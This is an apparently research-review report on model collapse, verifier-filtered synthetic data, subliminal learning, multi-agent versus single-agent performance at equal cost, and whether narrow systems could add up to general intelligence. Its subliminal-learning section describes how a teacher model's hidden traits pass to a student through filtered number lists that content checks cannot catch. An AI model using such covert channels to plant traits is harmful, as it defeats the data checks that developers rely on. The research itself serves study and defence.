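AlphaGo Zero started with random parameters and no human games, so its knowledge of good play had to come from the rules, which determine the legal moves and the winner. If the program had instead scored finished games with its own estimate *v*, every estimate would have matched its target, and training would not have corrected the wrong ones.

Imitating people produced a weaker player. Silver and colleagues trained another network with the same architecture to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted them more accurately than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught network was beating it within 24 hours of training. The method also works in other games. According to DeepMind (2018), the successor program AlphaZero was also given only the basic rules of each game, and it outperformed the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training.

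Unlike games, most tasks don't have rules that determine who won, so developers rely on software tests, proof checkers or other models to judge the outputs. Without such an outside signal, a series of models can usually at best keep what the first one learned.

### Model collapse

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) uses the term "model collapse" for the loss of information when generations of models train on each other's outputs. The models first lose rare cases. Later, they produce a narrow range of outputs that barely resemble the original data.

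A normal distribution, or Gaussian, shows how this happens. Suppose we draw 100 samples from a normal distribution with variance *σ²* and use their mean and variance to define a new one. We then discard the samples, draw 100 more from the new distribution, and repeat.

The standard maximum-likelihood fit sets the variance to the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. This slightly underestimates the true variance, because samples lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. The mean of *n* samples has a variance of *σ²/n*, so the expected fitted variance is *σ²* − *σ²/n*, or (1 − 1/*n*)*σ²*. With 100 samples, each generation multiplies the expected variance by 0.99. After 100 generations, the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 36.6% of the original.

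Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* corrects the underestimate and keeps the expected variance constant. But Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. This is possible because the random changes multiply. For example, a 20% rise followed by a 20% fall leaves 96% of the original variance. After 100 generations, a typical run has lost almost two thirds of its variance, while in a few runs the variance has grown enough to keep the average constant.

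Rare words disappear in a similar way. If a word appears once on average in each generated dataset, it has about a 37% chance of being absent from the next one. A later model trained only on a dataset without the word can't recover it.

Larger datasets greatly slow model collapse. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) found that a Gaussian takes roughly *n* generations to collapse with *n* samples in each, and that the time to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text. With a million samples per generation, chance alone would take about a million generations to collapse the Gaussian. However, more samples don't remove the errors that occur when a model is too simple for its data or when training finds a poor fit.

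Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. The model then generated the next 64 tokens for every 64-token passage in the training set, and these continuations became the training set for the next generation. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would be as hard to predict among, so lower is better. The model trained on the real articles had a perplexity of 34. When later generations used no original data, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation included a random 10% of the original data, perplexity rose only slightly, though these models also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five.

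In one example, the prompt was about medieval church towers, and the ninth-generation model continued it with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The experiment may overstate how fast models would degrade in practice, because its models generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so leaves out unusual ones.

### Keeping the original data

The Gaussian example discards the old data in each generation. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) argues that assuming data accumulate is more realistic, since new text on the internet is added to the old text rather than replacing it.

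"Is Model Collapse Inevitable?" (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) trained series of small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on a collection of simple children's stories. Each model generated a new collection of the same size for training the next. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the error on held-out stories rose from model to model. When the new stories were added to the old ones, the error stayed the same or fell. The larger training sets don't fully explain this, because the error still rose, though more slowly, with equally large sets of purely synthetic stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so keeping a fixed source of good data helped even though people hadn't written it.

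The mathematics is simplest for linear models, such as a straight line fitted to noisy points. Suppose fitting the first model to the original data produces one unit of squared error.

- If each dataset replaces the last, each new model adds another unit, so the error after *n* models is *n*.
- If the data accumulate, the *i*-th dataset makes up only 1/*i* of the total. Its random error shifts the fit by 1/*i* as much, and so adds only 1/*i*² units of squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds *π²*/6, or about 1.64.
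- If each model trains on a purely synthetic dataset *i* times the original size, the *i*-th model adds 1/*i* units. The total grows slowly but without limit.

| Number of models | Replace the data | Replace it with ever larger sets | Keep all the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

Models may not improve even when their error is limited, and accumulation doesn't always stop the decline. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models to generate pictures of faces, accumulation only slowed the decline. Later models still varied major features but no longer seemed to produce details such as glasses.

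Later papers mostly support keeping real data. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) cites several studies in which adding to the original data instead of discarding it kept the error bounded. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a theoretical result that the training set must retain a non-negligible share of real data. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) cites analyses in which severe collapse depends on strong assumptions. So generated text on the web probably won't ruin future models by itself, but developers have good reason to keep text from before generated text became common.

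### Filtered and verified data

Keeping old data limits the loss, but a good filter can produce a gain. In the previous section, the company's best checker raised the share of right answers from 70% to 92%. If next year's writer trains on the accepted answers and is right 92% of the time, filtering its answers with the same checker produces a training set that is 98% right.

This is optimistic because it assumes that the checker's mistakes are random. If the checker can't recognise an outdated memo, answers based on one will pass every year, and each new writer will learn them. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses this problem for linear models. In one round of training, filtering reduces random error but may add the checker's own bias. Over many rounds, if the amount of accepted data keeps growing, the model approaches the values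 that the checker is biased towards.

For example, suppose the true value is 10, the verifier favours 11, and each round halves the model's distance from 11. A model that starts at 7 moves to 9, 10, 10.5 and 10.75. It reaches the right answer after two rounds and then moves past it. A model that starts at 10 only gets worse. A stricter verifier changes only how quickly the model approaches 11.

Yi and colleagues also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and repeatedly retrained it on its own output. A second model, called a verifier, had learned from real digits and selected the most realistic 10% of the output for each digit. After 40 rounds, the best generator scored 21.2 on a measure of distance from real images, close to the 17.6 scored by a generator trained on 60,000 real images. But the strongest verifier had trained on those 60,000 images, so the generator was indirectly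 learning from them. With weaker verifiers, progress stopped early or reversed, and without a verifier the images got much worse.

When the filter kept the outputs most similar to human-written summaries, a small language model's news summaries improved for several rounds and then levelled off. Without a filter, the model's score fluctuated around its starting level over 15 rounds, so unfiltered training didn't cause a clear collapse here.

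Other research assumes different kinds of verifier. Yi and colleagues describe a 2025 analysis by Feng and colleagues in which a classifier switches sharply between complete failure and perfect accuracy. The model developed by Yi and colleagues instead predicts gradual changes. They also cite work showing that a filter that always favours the highest-scoring outputs eventually destroys variety. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* proposes choosing training images by entropy, a measure of variety, and reports gains in image quality and the ability to generate new images.

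### Subliminal learning

Filters usually check what an output contains, but training data can transmit traits that don't appear in its content. Cloud and colleagues named this subliminal learning in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter removes every response that contains anything except numbers and separators. A student model trains on the remaining responses, without the instruction, and sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal.

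Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but only for some animals in Qwen2.5-7B. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that traits also passed through computer code and written reasoning. Traits passed only when the teacher and student started from the same model, or from models that behaved alike.

The reason is that two copies of a model use the same parameters for the same purposes. If a change *t* to the parameters gives the teacher its preference, it also slightly alters the teacher's number sequences. Training on these produces a change *d* in the student. The squared distance between the two models' parameters goes from |*t*|² to

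|*t* − *d*|² = |*t*|² − 2*t·d* + |*d*|²

If *d* points even partly in the same direction as *t*, then *t·d* is positive, and a small enough step brings the student closer to the teacher. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that the part of the change that points along *t* also strengthens the preference. Cloud and colleagues proved that if the student and teacher share a starting point, a small enough step of imitation on any data can't move the student away from the teacher, as measured by the teacher's training objective. In a model with a different starting point, the parameters that affect numbers may have no similar connection to cats.

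*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the teacher and student must therefore share a starting point. Tang and colleagues found that this isn't necessary, in tens of thousands of training runs with small Pythia models. The table shows how often students ended up with a stronger preference than every control student. The control students had trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference.

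| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median rise in those students |
|---|---|---|
| The same trained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting parameters only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the original training data only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer between unrelated models was weak but occurred more often than chance would explain. Part of the signal is in how often each number appears. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, 40–92% of the effect remained in Pythia models and 5–36% in OLMo models.

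The effect also depends on the training method. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also reports that the effect needs such low-rank training, but Tang and colleagues found it when training all the parameters of a Pythia model. In Nief and colleagues' tests, the effect also depended on the instructions at the start of the prompt. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the instructions were the same in training and testing. When tested without instructions, it mentioned them in 12.9%, close to the original model's 8.9%.

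Vo and colleagues followed a preference for owls through ten generations of Qwen2.5-7B. Each generation was a fresh copy of the original model, trained only on numbers its predecessor generated. The share of answers that mentioned owls fell from 100% in the teachers to 55.6% in the first students and 21.1% in the tenth generation. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. These figures come from three chains, two of which Vo and colleagues chose because many of the teacher's responses passed the filter.

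A model could also have the preference without showing it. When the test omitted the usual instructions, the tenth generation never mentioned owls. Vo and colleagues then measured how its internal activity differed from the original model's and added that difference to the original model, which then mentioned owls in 19% of its answers, even without the instructions.

### When successive models gain or lose ability

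Each model improves on the last when its training data are better than what the last model produces by itself and it can learn the difference. In AlphaGo Zero, search found better moves and the rules of Go determined who won. For language models, a stronger teacher, software tests or a well-informed verifier can make the training data better. The gains stop when the search or verifier no longer finds anything better than the model's usual output, or when the next model is too small to imitate the better output.

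Models lose ability when each one trains only on its predecessor's unfiltered output, especially if the datasets are small or leave out unusual cases. Keeping the original data prevents much of this loss. Filtering the output with a biased verifier can help a poor model but harm a good one, so a verifier that worked for several generations may need replacing.

A series of models can also improve on the task its developers measure while passing other traits from one model to the next. Developers can't rule this out just by checking the content of the training data, particularly when teacher and student come from the same original model.

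## Composed systems against single models at equal cost

A composed system can be more capable than a single model and still be a poor use of money if the single model could have done as well with the same resources. We can't tell from most published comparisons whether it could, because the composed system also gets more tokens, more attempts or better tools. Google's first Gemini result on MMLU, which used 32 calls per question, was an early example.

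### Separating composition from a larger budget

Let *S(B)* be the score of a composed system with budget *B*, and *M(B)* the score of the best single model with that budget. A test that gives the system a large budget *B₂* and the model a small one *B₁* measures *S(B₂) − M(B₁)*. This difference has two parts:

*S(B₂) − M(B₁) = [S(B₂) − M(B₂)] + [M(B₂) − M(B₁)]*

The first bracket is the gain from composition at equal cost, and the second is what the single model would gain from the larger budget. Suppose a model scores 40%, and a team of agents with four times the budget scores 55%. If the model alone would score 50% with that larger budget, composition accounts for 5 of the 15 points.

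Unequal budgets matter less when a composed system has the larger budget and still does worse than a single agent, because a smaller budget would probably not have changed the result.

The comparison also depends on what counts as cost. Agents that work in parallel save time but not tokens, and a team whose members all read the same documents processes them several times. A single model may also be unable to use a larger budget, because its context window fills up or because it stops reasoning early. *M(B)* then levels off. If the team's score keeps rising past that level, its ability to use a larger budget is a real advantage, even though the comparison is no longer at equal cost.

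### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product that illustrates this case for spending more. A lead agent plans the research and creates sub-agents, usually three to five, that search in parallel. Each has its own context window and returns only its main findings. The lead agent then either starts more searches or writes the report, and a final agent adds the citations.

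A system with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as the sub-agents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal test. This gain is relative, so it could mean a rise from 10% to 19% or from 40% to 76%. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The system split up the companies and succeeded, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

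Anthropic reports that its agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. If these averages come from similar tasks, a multi-agent system uses nearly four times as many tokens as one agent. On BrowseComp, a separate test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens on the problem.

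The system outperformed its best component, but the test doesn't show how much of the gain a single agent with four times the tokens would have matched. On the board-member task, the single agent might have run out of context. Anthropic adds that teams of agents are a poor fit for tasks whose parts depend heavily on each other, including most coding tasks.

### A comparison of 260 configurations

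Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, set out to compare teams and single agents with the same prompts, tools and budget. They have since revised the paper, which first appeared in December 2025. It covers five designs:

- A single agent works in a loop with tools.
- In the independent design, three agents work alone, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote.
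- In the centralised design, an orchestrator directs three sub-agents for up to five rounds.
- In the decentralised design, three agents debate for three rounds.
- The hybrid design has an orchestrator and also lets the sub-agents exchange some messages.

The study tests whether several agents do better than one. Because even a single agent is a composed system, it doesn't test whether composition helps at all.

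Kim and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four benchmarks and eight of those models on two more, for a total of 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark. The table shows the single agent's average score on each benchmark and the relative change in that score with the best and worst types of team.

| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
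|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| WorkBench | Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software bugs | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
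| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

On financial analysis, the score rose from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. Across all benchmarks and types of team, the average change was −0.3%, so large gains and losses almost cancelled out.

Records of the runs show why finance and crafting differed so much. To assess a merger, one agent can study regulatory news, another the company's filings and a third the effect on its operations, and the orchestrator can combine their findings. A single agent worked through these sources in turn and covered less. In PlanCraft, a single agent could make a wall in three moves: look up the recipe, place the stone and craft the wall. The centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. Only the crafting needed its own agent, because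 looking up the recipe took one step and every agent could already see the inventory.

### Does a good single agent leave less to gain?

Kim and colleagues also fitted an equation that predicts a system's score from the model, the task and the design. In this equation, the effect of adding agents is proportional to 0.040 − 0.236*P*, where *P* is the single agent's score in standard deviations from the average. The effect is negative when *P* is above about 0.17, or a score of about 45%. They conclude that adding agents brings diminishing or negative returns once a single agent scores above this level.

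The general idea is plausible, since an agent that already succeeds leaves fewer failures for a team to fix. The exact threshold is much less certain, because it depends heavily on the first number, 0.040, whose 95% confidence interval runs from −0.074 to 0.155. The second number looks reliable if all 260 results are independent (p = 0.004), but results from the same benchmark tend to resemble each other. After an adjustment for this, a pattern as strong would appear by chance about one time in ten (p = 0.105).

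Kim and colleagues call this saturation effect their most robust finding, but a different term survives the adjustment. That term shows that systems score higher on tasks where the single agent scores higher, which is true of any test with easy and hard tasks.

On the two benchmarks added in the revision, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the 45% rule fitted 15 of 16 cases. But each score on these benchmarks comes from only 20 tasks and has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. A single agent that scores high partly through luck makes every team look worse by comparison, which would produce some of this pattern even without a threshold. Some averages also break the rule. Debating teams improved on a single agent that scored 62.9% on WorkBench, and centralised teams did worse than one that scored only 34.4% on Terminal-Bench.

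### What "17.2 times" measures

The study found that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 7.8 for decentralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 when an orchestrator checks the work. Single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks and independent teams on 63.0%, about 1.2 times as many, so the factor of 17.2 can't mean 17 times as many wrong answers.

The larger figures are "trace-level" estimates of the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the tokens in each run's records. They are consistent with the earlier finding that errors travel further through a chain without checks, but they don't measure how much a check improves the final answer.

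In the fitted equation, error amplification had no significant effect on the score, either alone (p = 0.658) or combined with the number of tools (p = 0.332). A third term was significant (p = 0.022) and suggests that amplification does more harm on tasks where a single agent performs well. Kim and colleagues think the differences between designs have more to do with wasted effort than with the spread of errors.

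### How equal were the budgets?

Kim and colleagues say that they matched the total number of reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per trial, but some of their other figures are hard to reconcile with this. Single agents and centralised teams succeeded about equally often over the six benchmarks (46.6% and 46.3%), yet single agents had about three times as many successes per token, so the teams must have used about three times as many tokens. The step limits also differed. A single agent could take ten steps, three debating agents could take 27 (3 × 3 × 3), and an orchestrator's three sub-agents could take 45 (3 × 5 × 3).

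If the teams did get more steps, their losses in the study are more convincing than their gains, because they did badly at crafting even with the extra steps. The extra steps might partly explain the improvement in financial analysis, although 28 percentage points would be a lot for them to explain.

The equation is also a weak basis for choosing a design. It accounted for 37.3% of the variation in scores on data left out of the fitting (cross-validated R²). A simpler version that used only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 36.0%, so the detailed measures of coordination added only 1.3 percentage points. The full equation correctly predicted the best design for 87% of the left-out configurations, but these came from the same six benchmarks as the data used to fit it.

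It did worse with three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, a web research benchmark. It predicted that the hybrid design would be best for all three, but other designs beat it each time. Even with these newer models, the best teams beat the single agents, by 48% to 45% with GPT-5.2, 50% to 36% with Gemini 3 Pro and 48% to 34% with Gemini 3 Flash.

### Adding more agents

Three agents sometimes beat one, so eight might beat three. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, tested teams of one to eight copies of the same model. The agents speak in turn for three rounds, each reading everything said so far, and then the first agent writes the final answer.

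The smaller models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, did worse with every added agent. The accuracy of the larger ones, with 70 or 72 billion, often rose to a peak and then fell. For example, Qwen2.5-72B scored 60.8% on abstract algebra with two agents, 72.6% with four and 64.7% with eight.

The decline could come from longer conversations if the model handles long inputs badly. To check this, Li and colleagues padded every conversation in the algebra test to the same length with neutral filler, and the inverted U remained. It also appeared when the agents debated more freely, with a peak of 75% at four and five agents and a drop to 50% at six. Li and colleagues attribute the decline to redundant and conflicting lines of reasoning.

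The curves are based on little data. Each subject had 17 questions, which every team answered three times, so the algebra scores correspond to 31, 37 and 33 correct answers out of 51. Li and colleagues also claim the inverted U only when at least two team sizes do as well as a single agent. This condition rules out curves that fall from the start, so the data could have contradicted only the later decline.

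The study doesn't equalise computation either. Over three rounds, two agents write six messages, and since each agent rereads all the earlier ones before writing, the team reads 0 + 1 + … + 5 = 15 messages in total. Eight agents write 24 messages and read 276. The rise to the peak may therefore come from the extra computation, but the decline after it can't come from a lack of computation, since the largest teams used the most. Kim and colleagues found similar limits when they tested up to nine agents. Performance peaked at seven agents for Gemini 2.0 Flash and at fewer for debating copies of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

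### Equal thinking tokens

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, controlled the budget more directly by giving one agent and five kinds of team the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before its final answer. The questions were "multi-hop", meaning they require several linked facts to answer. The single agent here answers in one call and has no tools, so this is a comparison between composed systems and a model that isn't part of one.

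The table shows the average accuracy of four models on two sets of questions. In the sequential design, a planner splits the question into steps, workers handle them in order, and a final call writes the answer. In the ensemble, a judge picks one of several separate answers.

| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
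| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

Comparing systems on unequal budgets can easily mislead. In these results, debate with 5,000 tokens beats a single agent with 500 by three points. But the single agent gains 3.7 points when it also gets 5,000 tokens, which puts it 0.7 points ahead of debate.

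The teams' lead at 100 tokens comes mostly from the Gemini models and is probably weak evidence about composition. The limit was too low for useful reasoning, and the Gemini interface controls thinking only roughly. The systems also didn't have to use all the tokens they were allowed. With a limit of 1,000, Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 220 to 290 tokens on average as a single agent and 480 to 570 as a sequential team, depending on which of the two got the question right. The single agent still scored higher despite using fewer tokens, which strengthens the result.

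Tran and Kiela explain it with a theorem from information theory. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything a single agent can read, and *M* the messages that one agent writes from *C* for another. Then

*I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)*

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about the other. If the company's writer has all the documents, it can produce the same memo that a researcher would have sent it and then continue exactly as it would have done with the memo alone. With ideal use of the documents, it therefore can't do worse.

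Real models don't make ideal use of their input. In the cup problem, the list of swaps already determines where the ball is, yet a transformer does better when each position is written out. Messages between agents can help in the same way, by stating results that the receiving model would otherwise have to work out, even though they add no information. Tran and Kiela accept that a team can outperform a single agent when the single agent has trouble using its context.

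They tested this by damaging the text given to Qwen3-30B. The single agent stayed ahead when they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, but the sequential team was clearly better at 70%. The team also did better when they replaced 70% of the tokens with a mask symbol. Adding irrelevant sentences on a similar topic narrowed the single agent's lead but didn't eliminate it. Teams may therefore be more useful for badly corrupted material than for material that is just long or cluttered.

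One model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was also an exception on undamaged text. On the harder set of questions, debate among copies of it reached 47.0%, while the single agent never got above 42.8%. When instructed to analyse the question for longer, the single agent reached 45.5%, which removes most of the difference.

Neither result applies directly to agents with tools. A team that searches the web can collect documents that a single agent never retrieves, and the theorem doesn't cover information outside *C*.

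### How teams lose their advantage

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) identified 14 kinds of failure. Kim and colleagues describe three groups of these failures: poor task specification, misalignment between agents, and inadequate verification. Raters appear to have applied the classification fairly consistently, with agreement of 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

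An early version of Anthropic's research system had a typical specification problem. The lead agent's only instruction to its sub-agents was to research the semiconductor shortage. One studied the 2021 shortage of chips for cars, while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025. To fix this, Anthropic had the lead agent give each sub-agent an objective, an output format, advice on sources and clear limits to its task.

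Misalignment between agents grows with the complexity of the team's design. Kim and colleagues counted misread messages, conflicts over who does what and agents with different pictures of the current state. These failures can't happen with a single agent. Their rate was 1.8% in centralised teams, 3.2% in decentralised ones and 12.4% in hybrids.

A team can also reach the right answer in its reasoning but leave it out of its final response. In Tran and Kiela's analysis of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the sequential team got 124 questions wrong that the single agent got right. The team's reasoning contained the correct answer in 23 of these. The single agent made this mistake less often, in 9 of the 72 questions that only the team got right.

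Coordination can also prevent failures. In Kim and colleagues' study, single agents left out facts they had already established in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases. The rate was 8.3% with an orchestrator that combined the agents' findings, but 24.1% when agents worked independently. Whether a team does better than a single agent depends on whether it prevents more failures of this kind than it introduces.

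### Google's mathematics system and a newer model

The strongest case for composition so far is Google's AI co-mathematician, which solved 48% of FrontierMath's Tier 4, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone solved 19%. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), by one of the problem writers, the problems were meant to be ones a professional mathematician would work on or hand to a collaborator, an advanced postdoc or an exceptionally gifted graduate student. Epoch created the tier because models' scores on the easier tiers had risen from 2% at the benchmark's launch to between 10% and 25% within months.

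Zheng and colleagues designed the system to use more computation to improve reliability, through repeated reviews, numerical simulations and citation checks. Its higher cost is deliberate, but it makes the comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro unequal in the same way as Anthropic's comparison.

Within about four months, a newer model had gone far beyond what an elaborate system achieved with an older one. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 Tier 4 problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). We can't subtract one score from the other to measure the gain, because Epoch had changed the problems in between. For a developer with a limited budget, waiting for a better model can be a serious alternative to building a better team of models.

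### Which kinds of "more capable" have support

The table sorts these results by the four senses of "more capable than its parts". Many of the teams consist of copies of one model, so their average part and best part are the same.

| Result | Beats average part | Beats best part | Beats it at equal cost | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, research | Yes | Yes | Not tested | Not established |
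| Kim and colleagues, finance | Yes | Yes | Uncertain | Not tested |
| Kim and colleagues, crafting | No | No | No | No |
| Li and colleagues, large models | Sometimes | Sometimes | Not tested | Not tested |
| Tran and Kiela, clean text | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | No clear case |
| Tran and Kiela, heavily corrupted text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
| Zheng and colleagues, mathematics | Yes | Yes | Not tested | Possible |

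Composed systems most clearly beat single models at equal cost on text that researchers deliberately damaged. They might also win at financial analysis, which would be more useful, but showing this requires a test in which the single agent can actually use as large a budget as the team.

Evidence that a team has a new ability would have to show the single model's score levelling off below the team's. Tran and Kiela's single agents did level off, at about 43% on average, but no team in the table above scored higher. The best candidates for such evidence are still the three problems that only Google's system had solved. GPT-6 Astra's later success doesn't count against them, because Astra wasn't one of the system's parts.

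## Whether narrow systems could add up to general intelligence

A group of models that does well only at financial analysis is still a narrow system. But some researchers think that enough narrow systems, properly connected, could do nearly everything that people can do. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) could then be achieved even if no single model had it.

### The argument

The argument has four premises:

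1. A system is generally intelligent if it is competent across roughly the range of tasks that people can do.
2. Each of those tasks splits into pieces that some available part can do.
3. Something in the system can split the tasks, assign the pieces, and check and combine the results.
4. Little gets lost when the parts pass information to each other.

If all four are true, the system is generally intelligent, even if none of its parts is.

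In one sense, it's almost trivial that simple parts can make up an intelligent whole, since brains consist of neurons. Schuurmans's language model could run any algorithm by answering 29 fixed prompts, so it could run a generally intelligent algorithm if one exists, but somebody would have to write that algorithm first. The more interesting claim is that parts with recognisable jobs, such as translating or searching, add up to general intelligence once someone connects them.

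Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1986) made an early version of the argument about human minds, describing them as societies of simple processes that have no intelligence of their own. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) applied a similar idea to AI and called it Comprehensive AI Services. Drexler defined a service as a system that does a limited task with limited time and resources. He expected services to cover more and more tasks, including developing new services, until together they amounted to general intelligence.

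The most recent version is the "patchwork AGI" hypothesis of Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They argue that AGI may first appear in a network of agents with complementary skills and tools, none of which is an AGI. The network could become general gradually, as agents gain skills, or suddenly, when someone introduces a better orchestrator. It might not need a central orchestrator if agents can find each other and buy each other's help.

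### Four agents write a financial report

Tomašev and colleagues illustrate the hypothesis with a financial analysis:

1. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks Agent B to find market news and company filings.
2. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
3. Agent D receives the figures and the market news, and runs code to analyse the trends.
4. Agent A combines the results into a summary.

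They conclude that the group can do financial analysis although no member can. But the members in their example differ mainly in their tools. B can search, C can parse documents and D can run code, so a single capable model with all three tools might do the whole job. The teams of agents that Kim, Gu and colleagues tested did much better at financial analysis than single agents, but the single agents could already do some of it.

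A also does the work that seems to need the broadest knowledge. It has to determine that a report needs filings, figures and trends, and it should detect when C has extracted revenue for the wrong year. Financial analysts worked out these steps long ago, but for a task that nobody has done before, A would have to generate the steps itself.

### Covering known tasks and learning new ones

Suppose 10,000 narrow systems together cover every job that exists today. Next year, someone invents a new kind of medical scanner, and hospitals need its images interpreted. None of the systems can do this, but a radiologist could learn to. If general intelligence includes the ability to learn new skills, as it does in François Chollet's definition, then having every current skill isn't enough to make the collection generally intelligent.

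Drexler agrees that general intelligence requires an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. He points out that we call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for knowing a lot, and that software can separate learning from knowledge. For example, a translation program doesn't need to contain the system that trained it. In his model, a task that no existing service can do goes to a service that trains a suitable one, and if that fails, to broader and slower research services. Shah (2019), in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, adds that a new service could be a combination of old ones.

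If this reply is right, the argument depends on how good the service-creating service is. In a comment on Shah's summary, Wei Dai gives the example of a service that predicts how disruptive a new technology will be. There is little past data to train it on, and old cases may not resemble new ones. A general-purpose reasoner might be able to make these predictions, but it could also replace many of the narrow services.

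Ngo (2019) raises a related objection in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*. People use the same mental faculties for most of what they do, so if many services need similar faculties, it would be more efficient to combine them in one system. It would be better still if that system could pick up new tasks as quickly as people do, without retraining. But Ngo thinks such a system would be an ordinary AGI rather than a service in Drexler's sense.

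### Tasks that resist splitting

Ngo also doubts that most complex tasks split into separate pieces. His comments on Drexler required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and that impression kept changing as he wrote. He doesn't see how one service could hold that impression while another wrote the comments.

Such a task can usually be split, but splitting it can take a lot more work. Suppose an editor wants to find contradictions in a book with 12 chapters. Giving each chapter to a different reader won't reveal that chapter 3 contradicts chapter 9. Giving each pair of chapters to a different reader takes 66 readers. Some contradictions appear only when three chapters are read together, and there are 220 groups of three. If any group of two or more chapters might matter, there are 4,083 groups to check. Readers could write summaries for each other instead, but the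 person who summarises chapter 3 may leave out the detail that causes a contradiction because it looks unimportant.

This is also why the premise about communication is hard to separate from the one about splitting tasks. A task splits well if each part can be done with little information about the others. Crafting splits poorly because each step depends on the last, and the same teams did badly at it.

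Ngo objects to modules whose jobs people specify, or at least understand, because people don't know the best way to divide up thinking. He doesn't rule out an AGI made of other kinds of modules. But if a service could be anything that does useful computation, he writes, each lobe of the brain would count as one. Shah similarly argues that in deep learning, training one system to do a whole task has tended to work better than designing its parts separately. He expected services to come first, because structured systems need less computing power, but he expected single systems to overtake them at most tasks.

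AlphaGo Zero, which replaced two networks with one, fits Shah's view, though it also learned differently from its predecessor. Google's mathematics system is evidence against that view. Its developers specified the roles of its coordinators and reviewers, and it outperformed the models inside it, although it had a larger budget.

### A dispatcher who follows fixed rules

A system could consist of a thousand specialists and a dispatcher who understands none of their subjects and only follows a rulebook to decide which specialist gets each task. If this system could do everything people can do, narrow parts would have added up to general intelligence, because no part would have had it alone.

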